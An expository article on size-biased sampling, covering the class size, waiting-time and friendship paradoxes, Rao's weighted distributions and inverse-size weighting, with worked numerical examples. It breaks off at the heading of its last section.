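# Why the average individual belongs to a larger group than the average group: size-biased sampling from friendships to civilisations

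## Average per group and average per member

In size-biased sampling, a group's chance of selection is proportional to its size. This happens whenever someone studies groups by asking their members. If every student in an 80-person lecture course and a five-person seminar reports on their class, the lecture course gets 80 reports and the seminar gets five. In sociology, the effect explains the friendship paradox, the finding that people's friends have, on average, more friends than the people themselves. In cosmology, it is the basis of an argument that most civilisations are less populous than ours. Both rely on the difference between the average per group and the average per member.

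Paulos (2011), in *Why You're Probably Less Popular Than Your Friends*, a column for Scientific American, imagines a small department that offers three courses, with 80, 15 and 5 students. The mean size of a course is (80 + 15 + 5)/3, or 33.3. This is the group average: the mean size when each group counts once. Now suppose that someone asks each of the 100 students how big their class is. Eighty of them answer 80, fifteen answer 15 and five answer 5, and the mean of the hundred answers is

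$$\frac{80\times 80+15\times 15+5\times 5}{100}=66.5.$$

This is the member average, the mean size of a person's own group when each person counts once. Both figures are correct. A department finding lecturers and rooms cares about the group average and, as Paulos remarks, is more likely to publicise it, while a student who wonders how crowded the next lecture will be should care about the member average.

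### The size-biased distribution

Write $p(n)$ for the share of groups that have $n$ members and $\mu$ for the group average. If there are $G$ groups, then $G\,p(n)$ of them have size $n$, and those groups hold $G\,n\,p(n)$ people between them. The whole population is $G\mu$. Dividing one by the other gives the share of people who belong to a group of size $n$:

$$p^*(n)=\frac{n\,p(n)}{\mu}.$$

This is the size-biased distribution. The number of groups cancels, so only the relative frequencies of the sizes matter. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013), in *Size bias for one and all*, define it for any nonnegative quantity with a finite, positive mean, which includes lengths and durations as well as head counts. Groups of size zero have probability zero under $p^*$, because an empty class has no students to report it.

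Each of the three courses has $p = 1/3$. The formula multiplies each group's share by $n/\mu$, its size relative to the average, so groups larger than $\mu$ gain weight and smaller ones lose it. The factor is 2.4 for the course of 80, 0.45 for the course of 15 and 0.15 for the seminar. The resulting shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which are the shares of students in each course.

Arratia and Goldstein (2010), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, use a cafeteria in which 100 students occupy 50 tables:

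| People at the table | Share of tables | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |

The average table seats two, so tables for two have a factor of 1 and the same share in both columns. People dining alone take up 40% of the tables but are only 20% of the diners. Tables of four are 10% of the tables and seat 20% of the diners.

### Mean plus variance over mean

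The gap between the two averages has an exact size, and the derivation is short. The member average is the mean of $n$ under the size-biased distribution:

$$\sum_n n\,p^*(n)=\sum_n n\cdot\frac{n\,p(n)}{\mu}=\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_n n^2\,p(n).$$

So it is the mean of the squared sizes divided by the mean size. The variance $\sigma^2$ of the group sizes (the mean squared distance from $\mu$, each group counting once) also contains the mean of the squares:

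$$\sigma^2=\sum_n (n-\mu)^2\,p(n)=\sum_n n^2\,p(n)-2\mu\sum_n n\,p(n)+\mu^2=\sum_n n^2\,p(n)-\mu^2.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\sum_n n\,p(n)$ is $\mu$. Rearranged, the mean of the squares is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, and putting this into the first line gives

$$\text{member average}=\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{\mu}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

For the three courses, the mean of the squares is (6,400 + 225 + 25)/3, or 2,216.7. Subtracting the square of the mean, 1,111.1, leaves a variance of 1,105.6. Dividing the variance by the mean gives 33.2, and adding the mean of 33.3 gives 66.5, as before.

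Since $\sigma^2$ is an average of squares, it cannot be negative, and it is zero only when every group has exactly $\mu$ members. The two averages are therefore equal if all groups are the same size, and otherwise the member average is larger. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

Feld and Grofman (1977), in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, applied this to a real university. In the spring of 1974 the State University of New York at Stony Brook taught 737 classes, with a mean of 40.5 students and a standard deviation of 65.8. The square of 65.8 divided by 40.5 is about 107, so the average student's class had about 147 people in it, more than three and a half times the figure for the average class. The university could have brought 147 down to 40.5 without hiring anyone or adding a single class, just by making the classes equal in size.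 (The calculation assumes that all students take the same number of courses. Where course loads differ, the formula averages over enrolments, and a student on six courses counts six times.)

Their figures for single departments show how much the gap between the two averages depends on the spread of class sizes. French taught 33 courses of fairly similar size, with a group average of 17 and a member average of 20. Music taught 30 courses, with a group average of 55 and a member average of 659. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so at least one music class must have had at least 659 students. Classics taught one course, of 18 students, so both averages were 18.

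The ratio of the member average to the group average equals $1+\sigma^2/\mu^2$, and Arratia and Goldstein point out that it can take any value from 1 up to infinity. A town with a thousand people living alone and one barracks of a thousand soldiers has a group average of just under 2 and a member average of 500.5. The ratio is infinite when the distribution has such a heavy tail of large groups that the mean squared size is infinite but the mean size is finite.

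The groups can also be intervals of time. Suppose the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, with an average of 10. A passenger who arrives at a random moment has a three in four chance of arriving during a long gap, because long gaps fill three quarters of the day. The average gap for such a passenger is therefore 12.5 minutes, and the average wait is half of that, 6.25 minutes, rather than the 5 minutes one would expect from the timetable average.

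In *Why Your Friends Have More Friends than You Do* (1991), Feld derived the same expression, mean plus variance over mean, for numbers of friends. He proposed "class size paradox" as the generic name for all such cases, though he observed that many of them don't seem paradoxical to anyone, such as the fact that most cities are small but most people live in large ones. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, instead use the name "inspection paradox" for class sizes, gaps between buses and numbers of friends.

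### Medians

Feld's remark about cities is closer to a claim about medians than about means. The median group has as many groups above it in size as below. The median individual's group is the size at which half of all individuals live in larger groups and half in smaller ones. It is never smaller than the median group, because the factor $n/\mu$ rises with $n$.

For any size $t$, the share of people who live in groups larger than $t$ is at least the share of groups that are larger than $t$. If $t$ is at or above the group average, every group larger than $t$ has a factor above 1, so these groups' share of the people is at least their share of all groups. If $t$ is below the group average, every group of size $t$ or less has a factor below 1, so these smaller groups' share of the people is at most their share of all groups. The groups larger than $t$ contain everyone else, so their share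 of the people is at least their share of all groups.

In the cafeteria, tables with more than one person are 60% of the tables and hold 80% of the students. For more than two people the figures are 30% and 50%, and for more than three, 10% and 20%. Arratia and colleagues prove the general result, that the share of members in groups above any given size is at least as large as the share of groups above that size. They use a standard inequality about the correlation of two increasing functions, and describe the size-biased distribution as lying above the original one. Every percentile of the size-biased distribution, including the median, is therefore at least as high as in the original. In Paulos's department, the median course has 15 students, and the median student is in the course with 80 students.

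Countries are a more dramatic example. In *Apocalypse Now?*, the cosmologist Fergus Simpson (2016) ranked 233 states by population. The median country was Slovakia, 117th on the list, with 5.4 million people. The median individual's country, with as many people living in larger countries as in smaller ones, was Pakistan, sixth on the list, with 192 million people, about 35 times as many as Slovakia. Over 48% of the world's population lived in countries between the two, which is close to the maximum, because only half of humanity can live in countries smaller than the median individual's. In *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*, Simpson (2016) calculates that over 98% of people live in a country larger than the median one, which leaves less than 2% for Slovakia and the hundred-odd countries and territories below it.

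In the 2023 figures, Slovakia is still the median country, now 119th of 237 countries and territories. The median individual, previously in Pakistan, now lives in Brazil, which has 211 million people.

### What does not follow

It is tempting to conclude that most people are in larger-than-average groups. They may not be. Take 99 groups of 10 people and one group of 110. There are 1,100 people in 100 groups, so the group average is 11. The member average is

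$$\frac{99\times 10^2+110^2}{1{,}100}=\frac{22{,}000}{1{,}100}=20.$$

The member average is 20, nearly double the group average of 11. This agrees with the identity, since the variance is 99 and 11 + 99/11 = 20. Yet 990 of the 1,100 people, or 90%, are in groups of 10, which is below the group average. The 10% of people in the one large group account for all of the excess.

The claim that the average individual's group is larger than the average group is therefore reliable only when it compares a mean with a mean or a median with a median. Mixed comparisons can reverse the result, as they do here, where the median individual's group has 10 members and the mean group size is 11. Lee (2025), in *Friendship-paradox paradox*, makes the corresponding point about networks. The classical result on means does not determine how many people have fewer friends than their friends do on average.

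Most people live in a country larger than the average country. On the 2023 figures, the average country or territory has about 34 million people, and about 84% of humanity lives somewhere larger than that. This majority depends on how country sizes vary, so establishing it requires population data. The member average for countries is about 580 million, which describes no one's situation well. No country is that size, since the United States has 343 million people and the next country up, China, has 1.42 billion. Nearly two thirds of people live in a country smaller than the member average.

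The median group and the median individual's group can be the same size even when group sizes vary. In the example of the hundred groups, both have 10 members. In *Apocalypse Now?* Simpson writes that denying any gap between the two medians amounts to claiming that all groups are identical in size. That is right for the smooth, continuous distributions in Simpson's calculations, but it fails when many groups share one size, and it can fail for a handful of distinct sizes too (with groups of 9, 10 and 11, both medians are 10). In every case, at least half of all people live in groups at least as large as the median group.

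All these calculations assume that someone picks members at random by a known procedure. A person who reasons only from their own membership has one data point, cannot see the other groups, and was not picked by any procedure. Whether such a person may use the size-biased distribution is disputed. The physicists Hartle and Srednicki, whom Simpson quotes but disagrees with, hold that no observational data support the assumption that we are typical of any class of observers.

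## Recovering group sizes from what members report

A college registrar can look up the size of every class, but a researcher who has only the students' answers must infer group sizes from what members report. The researcher first needs to establish what was sampled to produce each report and how many chances each group had of entering the sample. They can then reweight the reports to correct for unequal chances, and should check whether the sample is good enough for the correction to work.

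### What was a single draw?

In 1966 a Moroccan statistical institute ran two surveys to find out how long tourists stayed in the country. The 3,000 tourists surveyed in hotels reported an average stay of 17.8 days, while the 12,321 surveyed at frontier posts as they left reported 9.0 days. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, recounts that planning officials were suspicious of the hotel figure and discarded it.

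Both figures can be right. Each stay ends in one departure, so every stay had the same chance of appearing in the frontier survey. But a tourist who stays for 20 days is around on ten times as many days as one who stays for two, and is ten times as likely to be there when the interviewer comes. The frontier survey drew stays and the hotel survey drew days. If we treat each stay as a group and its days as the members, 9.0 is a group average and 17.8 is a member average. By the identity for the member average, the two agree if the standard deviation of the stays was about 8.9 days. (This supposes that both surveys covered the same kind of tourist. People staying with relatives crossed the frontier too, but no interviewer would have found them in a hotel.)

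Class sizes are usually sampled by drawing students. *Why Your Classes Are Larger than "Average"* (Hemenway 2007, first published in 1982) examines the 111 courses that the Harvard School of Public Health gave in one quarter of 1980–81. The average course had 14.5 students, but the average for a student was over 78. Only three courses were larger than 78, with 105, 171 and 229 students. They held less than a third of the roughly 1,600 enrolments but account for almost three quarters of the student average, because that average depends on squared sizes. Without them, the student average would have been about 30.

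How the researcher reaches the students matters too. Feld and Grofman also looked at attendance at Stony Brook. The average class had 62% of its students present, but only 52% of all registered students were attending, because large classes had lower attendance. A questionnaire handed out in the classroom reaches only the students who turned up, so someone analysing the answers would have to treat each class's chance of being sampled as proportional to its attendance, even if the question was about enrolment.

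A researcher can measure family size by asking women how many children they have had, or by asking people how many children their mother had. The demographer Samuel Preston compared the two measures in 1976. His encyclopedia article *Family Size Distribution* gives the example of a population in which half the women have one child and half have seven. The women's average is 4. For every two women there are eight children, of whom seven report a family of seven and one a family of one, so the children's average is (7 × 7 + 1)/8, or 6.25.

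The two measures can even move in opposite directions. American women who had most of their children in the Depression of the 1930s ended up with about 2.3 each, and those in their peak childbearing years in the 1950s with about 2.7. For their children, the average family size fell from 4.9 to 4.5, so a historian who relied on the children's accounts would conclude that families were smaller in the baby boom than in the Depression. The children's average fell because family sizes had become more equal. According to *Defy Tradition, Save the World*, which reconstructs the distributions from Preston's 1976 paper, the earlier group had many more women with no children or one, and slightly more with nine or above. The standard deviation fell from about 2.4 to about 2.2, enough to outweigh the rise in the mean.

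Each generation of mothers is a size-biased sample from the previous generation's families. Suppose one family has two children and another has four, and half the children in each are girls. The smaller family has one daughter and the larger has two. If each daughter has as many children as her mother did, the average number of children per mother rises from 3 to 10/3. *Defy Tradition, Save the World* starts from the American distribution of family sizes in 1979, when the average was close to 3, and calculates that the average would rise to 3.3 even if every woman had one child fewer than her mother.

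Size bias can also provide a baseline for comparison. Rao discusses research on the family sizes of 242 alcoholics at three clinics in Ontario. Patients from large families would be common in any clinic, since a large family has more members who might become patients. Smart and Sprott therefore compared the patients' families with the size-biased distribution for the general population. Very large families were still more common among the patients than in that distribution, which supported the hypothesis that alcoholism is more frequent in such families.

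### Waiting for a bus

For a passenger at a bus stop, the draw is a moment, and the average wait is half of the member average for the gaps:

$$\text{average wait}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps. If buses run exactly on time, $\sigma$ is zero and the average wait is half the mean gap. Any irregularity makes it longer. This is the waiting-time paradox, which *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (2020) also calls the "bus paradox" and the "inspection paradox". The last name fits the general case because anyone who inspects a process at a random moment tends to land in one of its longer intervals.

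*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) uses the word "paradox" only when the average wait is longer than the average gap. From the formula, this happens when $\sigma$ is larger than $\mu$. Suppose three buses travel in convoy, so that the gaps are 1, 1 and 28 minutes. The mean gap is 10 minutes and the mean of the squared gaps is 262, so the average wait is 262/20, or 13.1 minutes. Most passengers arrive during the long gap and wait about 14 minutes on average.

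The boundary between the two cases is a service where a bus is equally likely to come in any minute, however long ago the last one left. The gaps then follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. *The Waiting Time Paradox, or, Why Is My Bus Always Late?* states that if such buses come every 10 minutes on average, the average wait is also 10 minutes. A passenger who has already waited 15 minutes has the same expected remaining wait as one who has just missed a bus.

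### Fisher, Rao and weighted distributions

One of the earliest scientific accounts of the waiting-time paradox is an essay by the Japanese physicist Torahiko Terada, who explained the effect and tested it with observations of trams in Tokyo. Masuda and Hiraoka (2020) translated the essay in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922*.

The general statistical theory came out of human genetics. In 1934 R. A. Fisher examined how "methods of ascertainment", the ways researchers find cases, change the frequencies they record. Geneticists typically found a family through an affected child. If both parents carried the gene for albinism but had no albino children, they looked like any other couple and never entered the records. A family with three albino children had three chances of being noticed.

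C. R. Rao, Fisher's doctoral student, met a related problem in archaeology. *On Weighted Distributions and Applications* (Pyne, 2020) describes how Rao went to Cambridge in 1946 to analyse skeletons from Jebel Moya, a cemetery in Sudan. After decades of poor storage, only 98 skulls were left. Rao wanted to estimate the average brain capacity of the original population, but large skulls are more likely to break, so the intact ones would give too low a figure. In two series of skulls, researchers predicted the capacity of the broken skulls from their remaining measurements and found that it was higher on average than that of the unbroken ones.

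At a conference in Montreal in 1963, Rao presented a formula that covers all these cases. Let $w(n)$ be the chance that a group of size $n$ gets into the record. The distribution of recorded sizes is then

$$p^w(n)=\frac{w(n)\,p(n)}{\sum_k w(k)\,p(k)}.$$

Rao called this a weighted distribution. Setting the weight $w(n)=n$ gives the size-biased distribution. For the skulls, $w$ decreases as size increases, and for couples with no albino children, $w$ is zero. G. P. Patil and Rao surveyed the applications in 1977 and applied the theory to wildlife populations and human families in 1978.

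Rao also asked lecture audiences around the world about their brothers and sisters. The 1,206 male students reported 3,734 brothers, counting themselves, and 2,501 sisters, so 60% of the children in their families were male. Families were weighted by their number of sons, since a family with three sons had three chances of having one in the audience and a family with only daughters had none. If the sex of each child is independent of the others, the bias comes entirely from counting the respondent, who is always male. Leaving out the respondents removes the bias and gives 2,528 brothers among 5,029 siblings, or 50.3%.

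### Weighting each report by one over the size

A researcher can't recover the group average just by adjusting the members' average downwards, because very different sets of groups can have the same member average. Hemenway lists four sets of classes that could accompany one course of 229 students and give a member average of roughly 78: 450 individual tutorials, 50 courses of 10, 25 courses of 30, or 25 courses of 50. The group averages in these four colleges would be 1.5, 14.3, 37.7 and 56.9. A researcher needs the individual reports to tell them apart.

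Suppose every student reports the size of their class, and each report of size $n$ gets a weight of $1/n$. A class of 80 then supplies 80 reports of weight 1/80, and a class of five supplies five reports of weight 1/5, so the weights from each class add up to 1. The sum of all the weights is the number of classes, and dividing the number of students by it gives the group average. In a random sample of students, the number of students and the sum of the weights shrink by the same factor on average, so their ratio still estimates the group average.

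The formula for the size-biased distribution gives the same result. The mean of $1/n$ over members is

$$\sum_n \frac{1}{n}\,p^*(n)=\sum_n \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n\,p(n)}{\mu}=\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_n p(n)=\frac{1}{\mu},$$

provided that no group is empty. So if $m$ members report sizes $n_1,\dots,n_m$, the estimate of the group average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{m}{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n_m}}.$$

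This is the harmonic mean of the reports. Rao points out that the harmonic mean of the hotel guests' answers in Morocco would have been comparable to the estimate from the frontier. Feld recommends the same weighting for estimating the average number of friends people have from one's own friends.

Take the department with courses of 80, 15 and 5 students, and suppose that 20 students answer in exact proportion to enrolment:

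| Reported size | Number of reports | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 1/80 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 3 | 1/15 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.2 |

The plain mean of the reports is 66.5. Dividing the 20 reports by their total weight, 0.6, gives 33.3, the true average group size. The last column also gives the whole distribution of sizes, since each size has a third of the total weight and so a third of the courses.

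The weight has to use the number of members who could have reported, which isn't always the size of the group. Demographers estimate adult mortality by asking people which of their siblings have died. A family of six siblings with two survivors has two chances of appearing in the survey. As *Improving the Measurement of Maternal Mortality* explains, Gakidou and King therefore proposed weighting by the inverse of the number of surviving siblings. Without such weights, a survey can underestimate mortality, because the families with the most deaths have the fewest people left to report them.

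### Small groups dominate the error

The correction worked perfectly in the table because exactly one seminar student answered. Suppose instead that a second seminar student replaces one of the students from the 15-person course, so the counts are 16, 2 and 2. The plain mean falls only from 66.5 to 66. The weights now add up to 0.2 + 0.133 + 0.4, or 0.733, and the corrected estimate falls from 33.3 to 27.3.

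If the only seminar student doesn't answer, the other 19 reports have a total weight of 0.4 and the estimate rises to 47.5. This is the average of the two remaining courses, (80 + 15)/2, because the correction can't restore a course that nobody mentioned.

Neither accident is unusual. If 20 of the 100 students, chosen at random, answer, there is a 32% chance that none of them is in the seminar, a 26% chance that two or more are, and only a 42% chance that exactly one is.

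Small groups cause these swings because a report from a group of size $n$ contributes $1/n$ to the sum, so one seminar student adds as much as 16 students from the lecture course. Errors in reports from small groups also change the estimate more. A seminar student who says 4 instead of 5 lowers it from 33.3 to 30.8, while a lecture student who says 90 instead of 80 raises it by less than 0.1.

The size of the sampling error follows from the spread of $1/n$ among members. The mean of $1/n^2$ under the size-biased distribution is

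$$\sum_n \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n\,p(n)}{\mu}=\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_n\frac{p(n)}{n}.$$

Write $r$ for the last sum, which is the average of $1/n$ with each group counting once. The variance of $1/n$ among members is then $r/\mu-1/\mu^2$. For $m$ independent reports, with $m$ reasonably large, the standard error of the corrected estimate as a fraction of $\mu$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu r-1}{m}}.$$

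In a large college with the same mix of courses, $r$ is 0.093 and $\mu r$ is 3.10, so the corrected estimate from 20 reports has a standard error of about 32%. The plain mean of the same reports has a standard error of only 9%, but it estimates the wrong quantity. Reducing the corrected estimate's standard error to 5% would take about 840 reports. A larger share of tiny groups increases $r$, so the correction needs more reports.

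The corrected estimate also tends to be too high in small samples. In the extreme case of a single report, the harmonic mean is just the reported size. Its average over everyone who might have answered is the member average of 66.5, so the correction removes none of the bias.

### Empty groups

The weights can't recover groups with no members because they only multiply reports that exist, and members would give the same answers whether there were no empty groups or a million. The harmonic mean therefore estimates the average size of groups with at least one member.

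Leaving out childless women substantially raises the average family size. In 2018 about 15% of American women aged 40 to 44 had no children, and the average for the whole age group was close to 2. Their children would have reported an average close to 3. Weighting each child's answer by one over family size would lower that average to 2/0.85, or about 2.35, which is the average among mothers. To recover the average for all women, a researcher needs the share who are childless from another source.

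A theory can sometimes supply the missing share. If both parents carry a recessive gene such as the one for albinism, each child has a one in four chance of being affected. The chance that no child is affected is $(3/4)^2$, or 56%, for a couple with two children and 24% for a couple with five. A geneticist who trusts Mendel's laws can use these figures to calculate how many carrier families are missing from the records. Gakidou and King likewise proposed extrapolating from a model to families in which no sibling had survived. In both cases the estimate of the empty groups comes from the model and can't be checked against the members' reports.

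### When the chance is not proportional to size

Inverse-size weighting assumes that a group twice as large is twice as likely to be sampled. Rao tested this on 304 families with albino children. If a family's chance of entering the records had been proportional to its number of albino children, 122 of the families should have had exactly one, but 149 did. The expected count is also 149 if the chance is proportional to the square root of the number of albino children.

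There is a simple way for something like a square root to arise. Suppose each affected child has a probability $q$ of coming to a researcher's attention, independently of the others, and the researcher records a family only once. A family with $t$ affected children then enters the records with probability

$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

When $q$ is very small, this is close to $qt$, which is proportional to $t$. When $q$ is close to 1, nearly every family with an affected child is included, so there is hardly any size bias among those families. When $q$ is one half, families with one, two, three and four affected children have relative chances of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, which are close to the square roots of $t$ (1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2). A thorough search therefore produces less size bias than a superficial one, and a researcher who weights by $1/t$ regardless of $q$ will overcorrect.

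Using the wrong weight can cause an error as large as the one it was meant to remove. If the three courses of 80, 15 and 5 had chances of being reported proportional to the square roots of their sizes, the plain mean of a large sample of reports would be about 52. Weighting by $1/n$ would reduce it to 18, when the true group average is 33.3. The right weight is one over the actual chance, here $1/\sqrt n$, and the estimate is the weighted mean of the reported sizes. The sizes alone are rarely enough to work out the actual chance. Rao could test the two rules for albinism because the underlying distribution could be predicted from genetics.

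A group's chance of being sampled can also rise faster than its size. When Rao asked 239 male professors about their brothers and sisters, 53.5% of the siblings were brothers, even with the professors themselves left out. This excess of brothers is only just statistically significant. Rao's guess was that men with many brothers might acquire better qualifications to compete for jobs, which would make their families more likely to be sampled than their size alone would predict.

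Correct weights don't fix the estimate if members leave people out of their reports. In a survey of 1,115 male heads of household in India, the men reported 1,325 brothers, not counting themselves, and only 1,014 sisters. The numbers were nearly equal among siblings under 20, and the shortage of sisters appeared only at older ages. Rao attributed this to families no longer counting married sisters as members of the household.

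Asking the wrong question has a similar effect. Suppose the interviewers in Morocco had asked hotel guests how long they had been in the country. On average the guests would have been halfway through their stays, so the mean answer would have been about 8.9 days. This is close to the frontier figure of 9.0 only because the standard deviation of the stays happened to be about equal to their mean. The harmonic mean would not have worked on these answers, since they are not the lengths of complete stays. Rao's method for such data requires the researcher to know the shape of the distribution of stays.

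### When the member average needs no correction

*Nobody goes there anymore, it's too crowded* (2016) quotes an anecdote of Hemenway's from the class-size article. Hemenway used to think a local fast-food restaurant was almost always crowded. One evening it was empty, and the manager explained that customers came in spurts and it would be crowded again in 15 minutes. Each observation was a customer's visit, and most visits happen during the spurts. An investor who wants to know how busy the restaurant is over a whole day should correct for this, but a customer who wants to know how long the queue will be should use the uncorrected average over visits.

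Feld makes the same point about roads. It may not matter much that a road is usually empty if most of the people who use it are stuck in rush-hour traffic. Paulos makes a similar point about population density in his Scientific American column. The average density of the earth's land surface is low, but most people live in cities, so they are more crowded together than the average density would lead you to expect. A planner deciding where to put buses or parks would want to know the density around the average person.

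The distinction also applies to characteristics other than size. Preston notes that 38% of American households in 1980 contained a child under 17, but 59% of the population lived in such a household. Someone selling one appliance to each household would want the first figure. The second shows how many Americans live with children, and a sample of individuals gives it directly.

Colleges usually publish class-size figures per class rather than per student. In *Perception Isn't Everything*, Umbricht and Stange (2019) examined the University of Michigan, where 57% of classes had fewer than 20 students. Students spent only 19% of their class time in classes that small, and nearly 30% of it with at least 100 other students. Umbricht and Stange propose weighting each class by its enrolment and its credits, a proxy for hours, so that the unit is an hour of a student's time. Their measure also includes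 discussion groups, which the usual statistics leave out. If a lecture for 200 students meets for two hours a week and each student also spends an hour in a discussion group of 20, the average class size over those three hours is 140.

The authors recommend that colleges adopt this measure but understand why few would want to go first. The U.S. News rankings gave points for the share of classes with fewer than 20 students, and a large university would look worse than its competitors if it alone reported class sizes as its students experience them.

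## Sampling people through their friends

A person's friends are a size-biased sample of the population. To see why, treat each person as a group whose members are the people who count that person as a friend. The group's size is the person's degree, the number of friends they have. Someone with 40 friends appears on 40 people's lists of friends, and someone with one friend appears on only one. As Feld argued in 1991, the first can make 40 people feel unpopular by comparison, while the second can make only one person feel popular. (The name "friendship paradox" came later. Lee and Jo trace it to work by Zuckerman and Jost in 1999.)

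Feld's data came from *The Adolescent Society*, James Coleman's 1961 study of 12 high schools, in which students named their friends. Feld counted a friendship only if each student had named the other. Eight girls at one school, "Marketville", had ten such friendships between them:

| Girl | Her friends | Number of friends | Mean number of friends her friends have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | Alice, Pam, Dale, Betty | 4 | 2.75 |
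| Alice | Sue, Pam, Dale, Jane | 4 | 3.00 |
| Pam | Sue, Alice, Carol | 3 | 3.33 |
| Dale | Sue, Alice, Jane | 3 | 3.33 |
| Jane | Alice, Dale | 2 | 3.50 |
| Carol | Pam, Tina | 2 | 2.00 |
| Betty | Sue | 1 | 4.00 |
| Tina | Carol | 1 | 2.00 |

The second column has 20 entries, so the average girl has 2.5 friends. If we replace each entry with that friend's own number of friends, the total is 60 and the mean is 3.0. Sue and Alice have four entries each and contribute 32 of the 60, while Betty and Tina have one each and contribute 2. The variance of the girls' numbers of friends is 1.25, so the identity for the member average also gives 2.5 + 1.25/2.5 = 3.0.

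Five of the girls have fewer friends than their friends have on average. Sue and Alice have more, and Carol has the same number.

Marketville had 146 girls with at least one mutual friend. Of these, 80 had fewer friends than their friends had on average, 41 had more and 25 had the same number. The average girl had 2.7 friends and the average friend had 3.4. The average of 2.7 excludes girls with no mutual friends, who are like empty classes because they are on nobody's list.

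The eight girls could correct for the size bias as Feld recommends in a footnote, by weighting each friend by the inverse of her number of friends. Sue's friends have 4, 3, 3 and 1 friends, so Sue's estimate of the average is 4/(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1), or about 2.1. Alice's estimate is about 2.8, and the true average is 2.5. Betty has only one friend, who has 4 friends, so weighting leaves Betty's estimate at 4.

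### Three versions of the paradox

"Your friends have more friends than you do" can be a claim about any of three quantities. The mean over links counts every entry on every friend list once, and is 3.0 for the eight girls. The mean over persons, 2.99, is the average of the table's last column, where each girl counts once however many friends she has. The third quantity is the share of people who have fewer friends than their friends have on average, here five out of eight. Lee and Jo call the claims about the two means the "link" and "ego" versions of the paradox, and the share the "paradox holding probability".

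The two means correspond to different ways of sampling friends. For the mean over links, a researcher picks one of the 20 entries at random, so each has a 1 in 20 chance. For the mean over persons, the researcher picks a girl at random and then one of her friends at random. Betty names only Sue, so her entry for Sue then has a 1 in 8 chance. Sue names four friends, so her entry for Betty has a 1 in 32 chance.

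Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld (2021) turn this into practical instructions in *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion*. If a researcher asks each randomly chosen person for one random friend, the expected degree of the friends sampled is the mean over persons. If the researcher instead asks for all of each person's friends and includes each friend with the same fixed probability, the expected degree is the mean over links.

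The identity for the member average implies that the mean over links is larger than the mean degree unless everyone has the same number of friends. The mean over persons needs a different proof.

Suppose there are $N$ people, each with at least one friend, and write $d_i$ for the degree of person $i$. The mean over persons is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j\sim i} d_j,$$

where $j\sim i$ means that $j$ is a friend of $i$. Each friendship enters this sum twice, as $d_j/d_i$ in person $i$'s average and as $d_i/d_j$ in person $j$'s. A positive number and its reciprocal always add up to at least 2:

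$$\frac{d_j}{d_i}+\frac{d_i}{d_j}=2+\frac{(d_i-d_j)^2}{d_i d_j}.$$

Adding up the 2s over all friendships gives twice the number of friendships, which is the sum of all the degrees. Dividing by $N$ turns this into the mean degree $\mu$, so

$$\text{mean over persons}=\mu+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{friendships}}\frac{(d_i-d_j)^2}{d_i d_j}.$$

No term in the last sum can be negative, so the mean over persons is at least the mean degree. The two means are equal only if every friendship joins two people with the same number of friends.

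Sue has four times as many friends as her friend Betty. The ratios of their friend counts, 4 and 1/4, add up to 4.25, which is 2.25 more than the 2 they would add up to if both had the same number of friends. Their friendship alone accounts for more than half of the gap between 2.5 and 2.99.

Feld calculated the mean over persons in 1991 but did not prove this result. Several people later proved it independently. According to Kumar and colleagues, Christian Borgs and Jennifer Chayes posted a proof in an online comment on a 2012 New York Times column by Steven Strogatz.

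There is no such guarantee for the share of people who have fewer friends than their friends do on average. It can't be 100%, because the person with the most friends can't be below their friends' average. But Kumar and colleagues point out that it can include everyone except one person. This happens in a star-shaped network, where the person at the centre is friends with everybody and the others are friends only with that person.

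### How the arrangement of friendships matters

The mean over links depends only on how many friends each person has. The mean over persons and the share below also depend on who is friends with whom. Feld illustrated this with 16 people, four of whom have three friends each and twelve of whom have one. The mean degree is 1.5 and the mean over links is 2.0 however we arrange the friendships. The other quantities depend on how many of the twelve have one of the four popular people as their friend:

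| People with one friend whose friend is popular | People below their friends | Mean over persons | Inversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 16 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 of 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 of 16 | 2.17 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 12 of 16 | 2.5 | 1 |

In the top row, the popular people are friends only with each other and the rest form six pairs, so everyone has the same number of friends as their friends do. In the bottom row, each popular person has three friends who know nobody else.

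The last column is inversity, a measure that Kumar and colleagues introduced. It is the correlation between the degree of the person at one end of a friendship and one over the degree of the person at the other, with every friendship counted twice, once from each end. It is positive if popular people tend to have friends with few friends. Kumar and colleagues prove that the mean over persons equals the mean over links plus inversity times a positive quantity that depends only on the degrees. For these 16 people that quantity is 0.5, so the third column is 2.0 plus half the inversity.

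Feld conjectured that, for given degrees, the mean over persons can't exceed $\mu+2\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the degrees. The bottom row reaches this limit, but some networks slightly exceed it. Suppose one person has four friends who know nobody else, and three other people are all friends with each other. The mean over persons is then 2.875, while Feld's limit is 2.82.

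Inversity can be positive or negative in real networks. Kumar and colleagues found that in data on 75 villages in southern India, it was negative in most villages for ties between individuals, but mostly positive when they combined the same ties into links between households. A researcher should therefore use the link procedure to find well-connected individuals and the person procedure to find well-connected households. On Twitter, the mean over persons was almost twice the mean over links, and on Flickr it was the other way round.

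### How many people are below their friends?

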